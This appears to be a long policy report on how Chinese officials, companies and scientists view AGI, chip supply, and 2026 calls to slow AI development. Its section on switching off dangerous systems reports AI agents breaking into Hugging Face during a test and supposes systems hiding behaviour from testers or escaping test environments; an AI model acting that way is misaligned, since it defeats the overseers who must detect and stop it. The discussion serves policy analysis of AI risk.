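In early 2025 the sceptic observed that nobody in China was building a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, as American companies were. By one estimate, China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered among small data centres. When the industry ministry named AGI as a focus of one funding round, it listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and described centres with only 1,024 chips. The sceptic attributed the absence of large clusters more to a lack of belief in AGI than to a lack of chips, while the believer blamed American export controls.

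The government has since become more ambitious. Exame reports that it wants clusters of up to 100,000 chips for the most demanding projects. But much of the national effort goes into linking distant centres. Training one very large model works best when the chips are close together, because they must constantly exchange results. A network of distant centres is better suited to running finished models for many users. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports that China has 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and quotes an official at a state research centre who expects running models to take up 85 per cent of AI computing capacity.

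The industry ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity is also lower than it sounds. Pogled.info reports that capacity grew by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, to 2,592 exaflops. At that rate China would reach the target in about a year and a half, while growth of 37 per cent a year would be enough to reach it by the end of 2030. Planners may expect a chip shortage to slow growth, or may have picked a number they were sure to reach. Either way, the target doesn't suggest that they think the next few years will decide a race.

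Chan's best evidence is that Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, although Exame reports that it allowed DeepSeek to buy some in early 2026. He argues that a government racing to build AGI would have let companies buy as many as possible. The limits are strong evidence against a belief that AGI is close, because someone who expected it in three years would want the best chips now. But the state could still want AGI. If officials expected it in 15 years, it would make sense to accept worse chips today in return for a supply that Washington couldn't cut off.

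### DeepSeek's founder and the state institutes

In early 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek suddenly becoming famous, Liang Wenfeng met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. People who believe the state is pursuing AGI see this as serious recognition of a man who openly says he wants AGI. Sceptics reply that the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Liang and Li Qiang supposedly discussed that year's government work report, which later promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones, but not AGI.

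The sceptic also notes that Li Keqiang, then premier, praised Alibaba's founder Jack Ma in 2013, years before regulators cracked down on the company. The government was also trying to reassure private business in early 2025, and Liang was a useful example of success. The meetings are therefore very weak evidence that the state is pursuing AGI.

State support for research institutes is better evidence. Besides Zhu's institute, Chan lists a general-AI institute in Chongqing and a new centre at the University of Science and Technology of China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute opened an AGI centre in 2024. Some of these institutes may use the term "AGI" loosely, but Zhu does not, and the state still backs him. In December 2026 the industry ministry said it would encourage research on brain-inspired AI and world models, according to 24 часа's *Основният сектор на индустрията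 за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*.

This supports the claim that parts of the state want AGI, or at least want Chinese scientists to pursue it. It also suggests that the government is willing to wait, since a government that thought AGI was three years away would have little use for research that may take decades to produce results. But governments fund many speculative ideas, and without the institutes' budgets nobody can tell how important this one is to Beijing.

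### What would settle it

The clearest sign of a race would be one national project with control over a large share of China's best chips. The state might take over data centres from Alibaba and Tencent, or give one laboratory several of the planned 100,000-chip clusters. China mobilised in a similar way for the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which built its first nuclear weapons and its first satellite. ChinaTalk notes that Xi praises that kind of mobilisation in general but hasn't applied it to AGI. In October 2026 the central government set up a state-owned National Data Group, but its job is to pool and sell data across the economy (The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*).

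A target date for AGI would show that the leadership expected it, as long as the target defined AGI. A promise to achieve *tongyong rengong zhineng* by 2030 would prove little if officials could later say that an improved chatbot met it. A sudden rush to buy foreign chips, even at the expense of Chinese chipmakers, would also suggest that officials thought AGI was near.

Chan would also look for a move away from open-weight models, because a country trying to protect a lead would stop giving its best models away. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories felt no government pressure to close their models, even though Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on the most advanced ones. Such limits would be an ambiguous sign, because a government might also restrict a model that was good at finding security flaws.

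Whether the state wants AGI at all is harder to test, because it could want AGI without spending much on it. The budgets of the state institutes would be useful evidence. If Beijing gave Zhu and his peers a growing share of its AI spending, it would be hard to argue that AGI was only a slogan.

A secret project could hide its purpose more easily than it could hide 100,000 chips, the electricity to run them or the fact that leading researchers had stopped publishing. But Hannas and colleagues say that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI. Foreign governments might therefore miss even those signs for a while.

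## Should AI development slow down? The replies of 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that leading laboratories slow down in three steps. The Hong Kong China News Agency listed these as outside inspectors inside each company, common safety standards among American companies, and worldwide coordination that includes China. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reports that he also asked for tighter limits on the chips, computing power and models that reach China, and predicted that these limits would widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

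Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him. Most Chinese replies addressed both halves of the essay at once, so it is hard to tell what the speakers think of slowing down itself.

### The foreign ministry and the state newspapers

On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody. He did not say whether companies should slow down, and the question, as Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) records it, was about China as a threat. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* nevertheless presented his reply as criticism of the executives' calls for a slowdown.

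China Daily was more direct in an editorial the same day, calling the executives' agreement a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win friendlier policies in Washington and keep investors excited about American AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper argued that limits on chips had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so Americans were turning to limits on software. It also objected that American companies wanted to write the rules before inviting anyone else. But it asked the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

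The day before, Global Times, a tabloid published by the *People's Daily*, had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", CNA reports. It added that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. This is hard to square with the claim that American companies have exaggerated that danger, but it is the newspaper's best argument, because a slowdown that covers only some of the leading laboratories leaves the others free to take the same risks. Amodei partly agrees, since he wrote that worldwide pacing would need China's cooperation.

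Also on 14 September, experts published the third version of China's AI safety framework. It said that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and that its development "may exceed human anticipation and control". Amodei had given the same reason for caution.

Two days later, Global Times took its suspicion further. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported the view of Chinese experts that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one share the aim of containing China. Qi cited Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who had said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. His remark shows that some American opponents of a slowdown are thinking about China. But if both supporting and opposing a slowdown count as containment, nothing an American says about the pace of AI could count as evidence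 against the experts' theory.

### One engineer's reply and the founders' silence

The best-known reply from someone at a Chinese laboratory is a post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek employee, published on his personal blog on 13 September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run a model's calculations quickly. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes parts of the post in English.

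Liu believes AI is becoming very powerful, and expects it to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with weak versions, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

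He also wrote that he keeps working on something that may end his career because, if he stopped, other companies would develop their models anyway and the result for him would be the same. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it no longer holds if everyone stops together, as a coordinated slowdown intends. Liu would still have reason to object to Amodei's version, because it would leave the most advanced models with the companies he distrusts.

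DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down, according to Zhang, and the state-owned business outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. There seem to be no reports of a public reply from Liang Wenfeng or the heads of Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot or Alibaba. Their silence doesn't show whether they agreed with Amodei, since a founder who agreed would have had to contradict the state press, and one who disagreed had little need to repeat what the newspapers had already published. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the 2024 red line against AI that improves itself without human approval, so he, at least, does not reject every limit.

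Some observers inferred the companies' views from their products. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relays a report by Nikkei Asia, says that Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month and describes this as a sign of how little they want to slow down. That may be true, but the releases are weak evidence for it, because companies had probably begun work on most of those models before Amodei published his essay. The companies' finances are a better reason to expect them to continue. Moonshot had just raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, and investors who pay that much expect better models.

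### Scientists and policy advisers

Scientists and policy scholars gave more detailed answers. Some spoke to the press in September, and others spoke at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Amodei now wanted laws that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and that both men said their companies had slowed their own work.

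In the table, Gao's and Gong's remarks come from Kanchwala, Zhu's from the Hong Kong China News Agency, and Liu's and Xiang's from Sputnik, which repeated a Global Times report. Xue's come from Kanchwala and from *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

| Speaker | Objection or worry | Concession or alternative |
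|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen, Peng Cheng Laboratory | "Development is paramount" | Restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals |
| Gong Ke, institute on China's AI strategy | Powerful people with vested interests should not set the pace | Safety rules like those in aviation; compulsory reporting of incidents |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua University | Companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits | Continual checks on how models behave |
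| Zhu Youping, State Information Center | Safety standards could shut out small firms and open-source projects | Accidents with AI agents could become frequent and systemic |
| Liu Shaoshan, Shenzhen research institute | Technology companies gain by making AI sound mysterious and dangerous | |
| Xiang Ligang, technology commentator | Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to hold it back | Cooperation between countries |

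None of the six endorsed Amodei's proposal. No one seems to have reported an endorsement from Andrew Yao or Ya-Qin Zhang either, although both had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence 11 months earlier.

Gao's position is closer to Amodei's than his slogan suggests. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), Gao said that regulators should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". But he would restrict a system that rewrites its own goals, which is one of the things people fear from recursive self-improvement. They differ mainly over when a limit should apply. Gao wants to restrict particular systems, while Amodei wants to slow the process that might produce them.

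Xue's warning is a problem for Gao's approach, because if a company can't tell in advance that its next model will exceed its design, a rule against such models may take effect only after someone has built one. Xue said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he preferred continual checks to a slowdown. Those checks work only if development is slow enough for the testers to keep up. If testers need two months to examine a model and a laboratory finishes a new one every month, the testers fall further behind with each model.

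Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and new technology go together. He wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. But airlines can't put a new type of aircraft into service until a regulator certifies it, whatever the market demand, and regulators can ground a type they have already certified. In 2019, China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash. The comparison supports Gong's demand for evidence and incident reports, but it also supports making developers wait for approval.

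Xinhua, the state news agency, did not mention the dispute in its report on the forum. It quoted speakers on trustworthy AI, education and Hong Kong's role as a bridge between China and the world.

### How near the danger is

In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to different expectations about recursive self-improvement. American executives think AI may soon improve itself too fast for people to control. Chinese companies are working on self-improvement too, Chan writes, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they think such rapid self-improvement is still far away. He believes Chinese policymakers share this view. If they do, they would see a slowdown as a large sacrifice now to guard against a distant danger.

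Chan argues that Beijing worries more about political and social risks. Officials don't want deepfakes of political leaders, or chatbots that contradict the Party's line on Taiwan or the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. They also fear that people will become dependent on chatbots, and that AI could help start a movement strong enough to topple the Party. Most of China's AI regulations address risks like these.

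He sees limited signs of change in two areas, cyberattacks and runaway AI. An American security company used AI to build an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion users. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration has warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents.

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. He and Chan could both be right, because Tse was talking about experts and Chan mostly about political leaders and founders. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about how Chinese leaders would react to evidence that a takeoff is close. If they are calm because they think it is far away, the evidence should alarm them. If they rank political stability above other risks, they might accept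 the evidence and still focus mostly on deepfakes and dissent.

Chinese experts may think the danger is closer than Chan's account suggests. At the Hong Kong forum, the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. They may have meant only that AI now does some of the work of building AI, which is much less than a takeoff.

The belief that China's own laboratories are far from a takeoff is also a weak reason to ignore the danger, because if an American company lost control of a system, that system could attack Chinese computers as easily as American ones.

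### Whether the side that is behind can slow down

Chan asks why Chinese companies would agree to slow down when they are trying to catch up. The cost to them depends on who slows and by how much. Suppose Chinese laboratories are 12 months behind:

- If both sides stop for six months, the Chinese laboratories are still 12 months behind when work resumes.
- If only the Americans drop to half speed, the Chinese laboratories catch up in two years.
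- If both sides drop to half speed, the difference in ability stays the same, but the Chinese laboratories need 24 months instead of 12 to reach the level the Americans have today.

An equal slowdown would therefore make the trailing side wait longer for today's best technology but not put it further behind in ability. Amodei's proposed limits on chips and models, however, are meant to slow China more than America, so a Chinese official could fear losing control of AI and still reasonably refuse them. The same official would have less reason to refuse an equal slowdown that both sides could check.

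A slowdown would be difficult to verify. Amodei wants outside inspectors to work inside AI companies, but CNA reports that China has not proposed this for its own companies and relies instead on standards, security assessments and outside testing. The US and Chinese governments would also suspect each other's inspectors of spying.

The country that is ahead also has a reason not to slow down. In September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead of China and wanted to stay ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If being behind and being ahead are both good reasons to keep going, no country will have a reason to slow down first.

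A slowdown might help Chinese engineers who hope to be "fast followers" on safety by giving them more time to copy American safety methods before their own models became dangerous.

### Amodei's motives

Many Chinese analysts thought Amodei was protecting his business. Global Times pointed out that his essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by going public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The company had also signed contracts for computing power worth $35 billion with one supplier and $45 billion with another. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. He added that Anthropic could present weak revenue growth as responsible behaviour.

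Like Zhu, Liu Dian of Fudan University pointed to the cost of compliance. If safety tests and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent at one that earns $100 million. This is a good objection to applying the same rules to every company. A government could address much of it by exempting companies that don't train the most powerful models.

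The timing and the contracts are weaker evidence. A company that wants all its rivals to slow down may keep buying chips until they agree, because it would fall behind if it slowed alone. The Hong Kong China News Agency also reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026 because of the state of AI safety, which doesn't fit the idea that the slowdown was a story for investors. Altman later said that slowing its work had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily verify that, but independent inspectors inside the company would make it easier.

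The Chinese analysts had better evidence for their claim that Amodei wanted to keep China behind. He said so himself, and Anthropic has published a paper on the two countries in 2028 arguing that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Chinese suspicion of his motives predates the September essay. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated a Chinese commentary on his earlier argument that a larger American lead would give the United States more time to make AI safe. The commentator complained that this argument subtly made China responsible for the risk.

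Zhang thinks that Chinese analysts misread Amodei because they try to explain his views through company finances and opinion polls, and miss the possibility that he sincerely believes both that AI is dangerous and that democracies must stay ahead. She once explained his outlook to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years, and he found it almost too simple to believe. Amodei's sincerity would not make his plan fair to China, however. A Chinese official who was convinced of it would still see a proposal designed to leave China further behind.

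### Switching off a dangerous system

Some people in China trust the state to stop a dangerous AI, so they doubt that they need a slowdown. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how officials in Beijing might respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible.

The Chinese government has unusual power over its AI companies. Officials can close a data centre quickly, and the threat of prison gives engineers a strong reason to be careful. Regulators are also drafting a compulsory national safety standard for AI agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

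But officials can switch a system off only if they notice the danger, find every copy and reach the machines that run it. They may not notice in time. In July about 700 OpenAI agents carried out more than 17,000 operations while breaking into Hugging Face, the Hong Kong China News Agency reports, even though OpenAI itself was running the test they were in. A system that hid its behaviour from its testers would be harder to catch.

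Officials would also struggle to find every copy of an open-weight model, and Chinese police can't seize a copy running on a server in another country. Global Times reports with pride that developers have built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series, and that Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face.

Cutting off the internet would be very damaging too, since it would interrupt payments, hospitals and factories. The more AI+ succeeds, the more of the economy would depend on systems that officials might need to shut down, and the longer officials might hesitate. Detaining the engineers could deter others, but it would not stop software that was already running.

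Supporters of open-weight models say that openness is a safeguard. The Hong Kong China News Agency calls an open model a "glass box" that researchers, companies and regulators can inspect. There is some evidence for this, as Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because the more restricted American models were less useful. But although defenders can study their own copy of an open model, they can't recall copies that other people have.

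### The Trump–Xi meetings of September and November

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September and urged governments to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News reports that by the end of the three-day visit, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but they did not agree to slow development.

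The United States called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Trump uses it for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the American name does not mean that Xi had agreed to discuss AI far more capable than people.

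The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

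China's official account of the meeting was less specific. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes China's promise of "an action plan on building a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and reports no mention of guardrails. The White House had not yet published its own account, so the evidence for the guardrails was Trump's statement. Xi may have agreed to them in private, or Trump may have been renaming the talks planned in September.

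Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Chinese officials therefore faced an offer to cooperate on safety together with new limits on China's computing power, the combination their newspapers had attacked in Amodei's essay.

In early December it was still unclear whether the November talks had taken place or the incident channel was working, according to Kanchwala. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng did not appear to have discussed the matter at the Shenzhen summit. Gong suggested in Hong Kong that the two countries begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other. Without a definition, officials would have to argue about each case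 as it happened. For example, they would have to decide whether it counts as an accident if a Chinese model escapes a British test environment but harms no one.

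## Where the groups' goals meet and conflict

Officials, companies and scientists in China depend on one another. Companies need official approval to launch a chatbot, to import Nvidia's best chips and sometimes to let an engineer travel abroad. Officials need companies to supply the models that AI+ is meant to spread through the economy. Most scientists who study AI's dangers work for state institutions. People who disagree about AGI therefore often support the same policies, though perhaps for different reasons.

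### Policies that several groups support

China's leaders want Chinese chips because Washington can't cut off the supply. Huawei and Alibaba want customers for the chips they make. Alibaba's T-Head chips are a growing alternative to Nvidia's, according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Moonshot doesn't make chips, but it has reason to want a second supplier. Paul Triolo, who wrote one of the Asia Society reports on the World AI Conference of July 2026, expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move smaller jobs to Huawei's chips first. He thinks the two companies will train their main models on Huawei's chips only if those chips prove reliable or Nvidia's become too hard to get. If Washington lifted its export controls, Moonshot could go back to Nvidia, but China's leaders would still want independence from American suppliers.

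Wide adoption has even more supporters. The leadership wants higher productivity, and companies want customers. City and provincial leaders want to impress their superiors, who judge them on jobs, business growth, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, according to Alvin Wang Graylin, another of the Asia Society's contributors. Liaoning, a province with a lot of heavy industry, responded to AI+ by aiming for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) called AI+ a "policy meme", a slogan that signals what the leadership wants and helps people across the system mobilise resources for it. The State Council gave the policy numerical targets a month later, but still left local officials plenty of room to decide how to pursue them. AI companies have earned less from adoption than they might have hoped. Graylin found that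 Chinese customers pay for AI that makes videos but spend little on text assistants.

Companies like open-weight models partly because a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, where free models attract developers who may later pay for a service. Kristy Loke, writing for the Asia Society, says China's leaders see openness as a way to become a reliable and affordable supplier of AI to other countries. Local governments also benefit because they can adapt a free model instead of training their own. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, defended open models on safety grounds in February 2025, though she admitted that they may be easier to misuse. Companies support openness only when it is profitable. Alibaba has kept some models closed, and heads of other laboratories told Graylin that this was a business decision.

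Officials and scientists both want China to have international standing, but for different reasons. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and gives China a leading role in helping poorer countries use AI. Scientists who fear that humans will lose control of AI want China at international meetings because they think the danger requires cooperation. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) judge in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that these scientists' fears are genuine, but that the government backs their work mainly because it wants a place in global discussions.

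### Foreign chips or Chinese ones

The clearest conflict is over Nvidia's H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. Washington banned and then allowed exports of the H20 to China in 2025, but Beijing in effect blocked its sale from about August that year. In January 2026 Washington approved exports of the H200, and that same week Chinese customs officers received instructions not to let it in. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Business Day's *China blocks Nvidia's H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million of the chips at about $27,000 each, a total of at least $54 billion, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

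Officials gave no reason for the ban. They may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, gain leverage before a planned visit by Trump, or buy time to decide. They were discussing exemptions for research and universities, which suggests they knew the ban would do harm.

By July the Chinese government had partly relented, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and still aimed for self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but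 that most of the chips must stay outside mainland China. This gives the companies more computing power while leaving most of the home market to Chinese chipmakers, who had 41 per cent of it by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*.

Graylin found that Chinese companies still trained their best models mostly on advanced Nvidia chips rented in other countries, because people who work with Huawei's chips consider them about two generations behind. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia made renting harder in November 2026 by telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. The US government tightened its own rules on such renting that month. American restrictions therefore push Chinese companies towards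 the domestic chips that Beijing wants them to buy.

### Computing power for research or for customers

A shortage of chips also forces companies to choose between research and sales. Lin Junyang said in January 2026 that his team at Alibaba used most of its chips to serve customers. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and uses 7,000 to answer users' questions, leaving 3,000 for research. If use grows by 30 per cent, it needs 9,100 chips for customers and has only 900 left for research. The company can raise prices or turn users away, but it needs revenue and Beijing wants wide adoption.

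Chinese chips might ease the conflict if companies could use them to serve customers and keep their Nvidia chips for research. Triolo thinks Huawei's new system, which links up to 8,192 chips, will be good at serving large numbers of users. Graylin doubts it will cut the cost of each answer much. If he is right, companies could free their Nvidia chips for research only by paying more to serve customers. The full system was not due until the last quarter of 2026, so neither prediction had been tested much.

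### Open models and travel limits

DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, but some of its staff need permission to leave China. The travel restrictions grew in stages. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. Singer and Sheehan report that some DeepSeek employees handed in their passports because they had access to information that officials might class as state secrets.

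In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval for any foreign trip. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Straits Times' publication of the report, says that officials choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies, but restricting staff at private companies is unusual.

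New State Council rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security". A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) said that officials could define such offences vaguely. Later that month, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to go abroad.

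The limits can be reconciled with open models, because downloading a model provides its parameters but not necessarily the training data, the failed experiments or the skill to build the next one. An engineer who moves to California takes much of that knowledge along. Officials became more worried about such losses after Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China.

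Officials may also restrict the models themselves. According to reports in July 2026, Beijing was considering export limits on advanced models. Officials had already met large companies to discuss how to restrict foreign access to the best ones. Graylin gives three possible reasons laboratory leaders still felt no pressure to close their models: officials had not yet consulted these laboratories, they disagreed among themselves, or they had a narrower restriction in mind.

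Travel limits can hurt the state too. They may make it harder for companies to recruit ambitious engineers and lead some people to move abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough for officials to stop them.

### Safety tests and launch dates

Companies have already fought one set of rules that could have slowed their launches. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI that would have required companies to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their models' answers, which no company could have done. Chinese scholars proposed changes at meetings and in articles, and Baidu, which had just released its chatbot to a limited group of users, quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version, published three months later, was much milder. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar,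 titled an analysis of the subject "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

That dispute was mostly about controlling content, but a company could make the same argument against the compulsory tests that Andrew Yao and other scientists want for dangerous abilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably best equipped to run such tests, but Triolo found little sign that it has the legal power to examine a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before launch. The laboratory also trains its own models, so a company might object to showing unreleased work to a competitor.

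Developers told Graylin that they already find the rules burdensome. Several argued that if the US government really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips, because companies short of computing power test less thoroughly. This argument is partly self-serving. A company with more chips could do more testing, but it could also use all of them to train a bigger model.

### How ideas reach officials, and come back

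Professors carry many policy ideas into government. Xue Lan chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms in 2021, including a call to ensure that AI is always under human control. Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai five years later. The phrase is too common to prove that he got it from Xue, but officials had a version of the idea long before the incidents of 2026. According to ChinaTalk, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the working group on AI safety standards in Committee 260, the body that publishes China's AI safety framework.

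Professors also have reasons to stay close to official priorities. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally Party officials, so university research tends to follow national goals. Zheng Nanning's lecture to the Politburo in April 2025 gave him rare access, but the leadership chose both the subject and the speaker.

Founders who meet China's leaders gain influence, but also attention they may not want. After DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi and Li Qiang in early 2025, officials in the company's home province of Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff.

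Registration has changed what regulators know. The Cyberspace Administration registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The official list of companies approved to launch AI products has more than 6,000 names, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Singer and Sheehan think the early rules on algorithms taught officials which information was useful and which demands were technically possible. They suggest that officials also grew less anxious about chatbots, because a bad answer reaches one person while a social media post can reach millions. If so, experience with real products changed official beliefs about one kind of risk. Companies learned from the process too, and many now treat safety as a matter of following government rules, which deal mainly with content.

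State investment gives officials another way to influence AI companies. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and says that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups. A government that owns part of a company can ask about its research and press it to use Chinese chips. Companies that hope to expand abroad often resist state investment, because foreign customers and regulators may distrust a business partly owned by the Chinese state.

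### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Scientists worried about AI gained a more formal channel in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared at an international summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai had spent much of 2024 competing for that role. The government avoided choosing between them by linking existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the Chinese name uses the word for "network" rather than "association".

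Singer and colleagues, who studied the Chinese association in mid-2025, thought its main job was to represent China abroad and advise officials at home. Several details support their view. They found no separate budget or staff and no sign that the association tested anything itself, although some of its members do. Britain's institute, by contrast, tests models and began with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The Chinese association's website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in Chinese.

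The document the association presented in Paris called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Two months later, Xi also called for early warning systems in his speech to the Politburo. Singer and colleagues think the association's members may have influenced him. The timing fits, but Chinese officials had already planned a safety supervision system at a Party meeting in July 2024, before the association existed.

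Even if the association does little itself, it could help its members by letting them represent China abroad, which gives them a better claim to officials' attention at home. But that standing depends on government support, so members may be less willing to criticise government policy.

### Who pays for independent safety work

Few people in China can make a career of AI safety outside the state. One writer in ChinaTalk met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on it full-time, but there were hardly any jobs for them beyond poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of posts. The writer blames a lack of money more than a lack of concern.

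China has many rich people who could pay. *Forbes* counts 539 Chinese billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion, about a quarter of the $8.4 trillion held by 989 American billionaires. But Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, only about 4 per cent of the $557 billion that American charities received. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese donations, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education.

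Two laws of 2016 help to explain the shortage. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the Party's leadership. Under the Overseas NGO Law, foreign non-profits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the police oversee the system. According to Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, many Chinese non-profits got 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad before this law and the same share from within China in the years after it. Western donors give an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, but little of that could reach an independent Chinese group even if the donors wanted it to.

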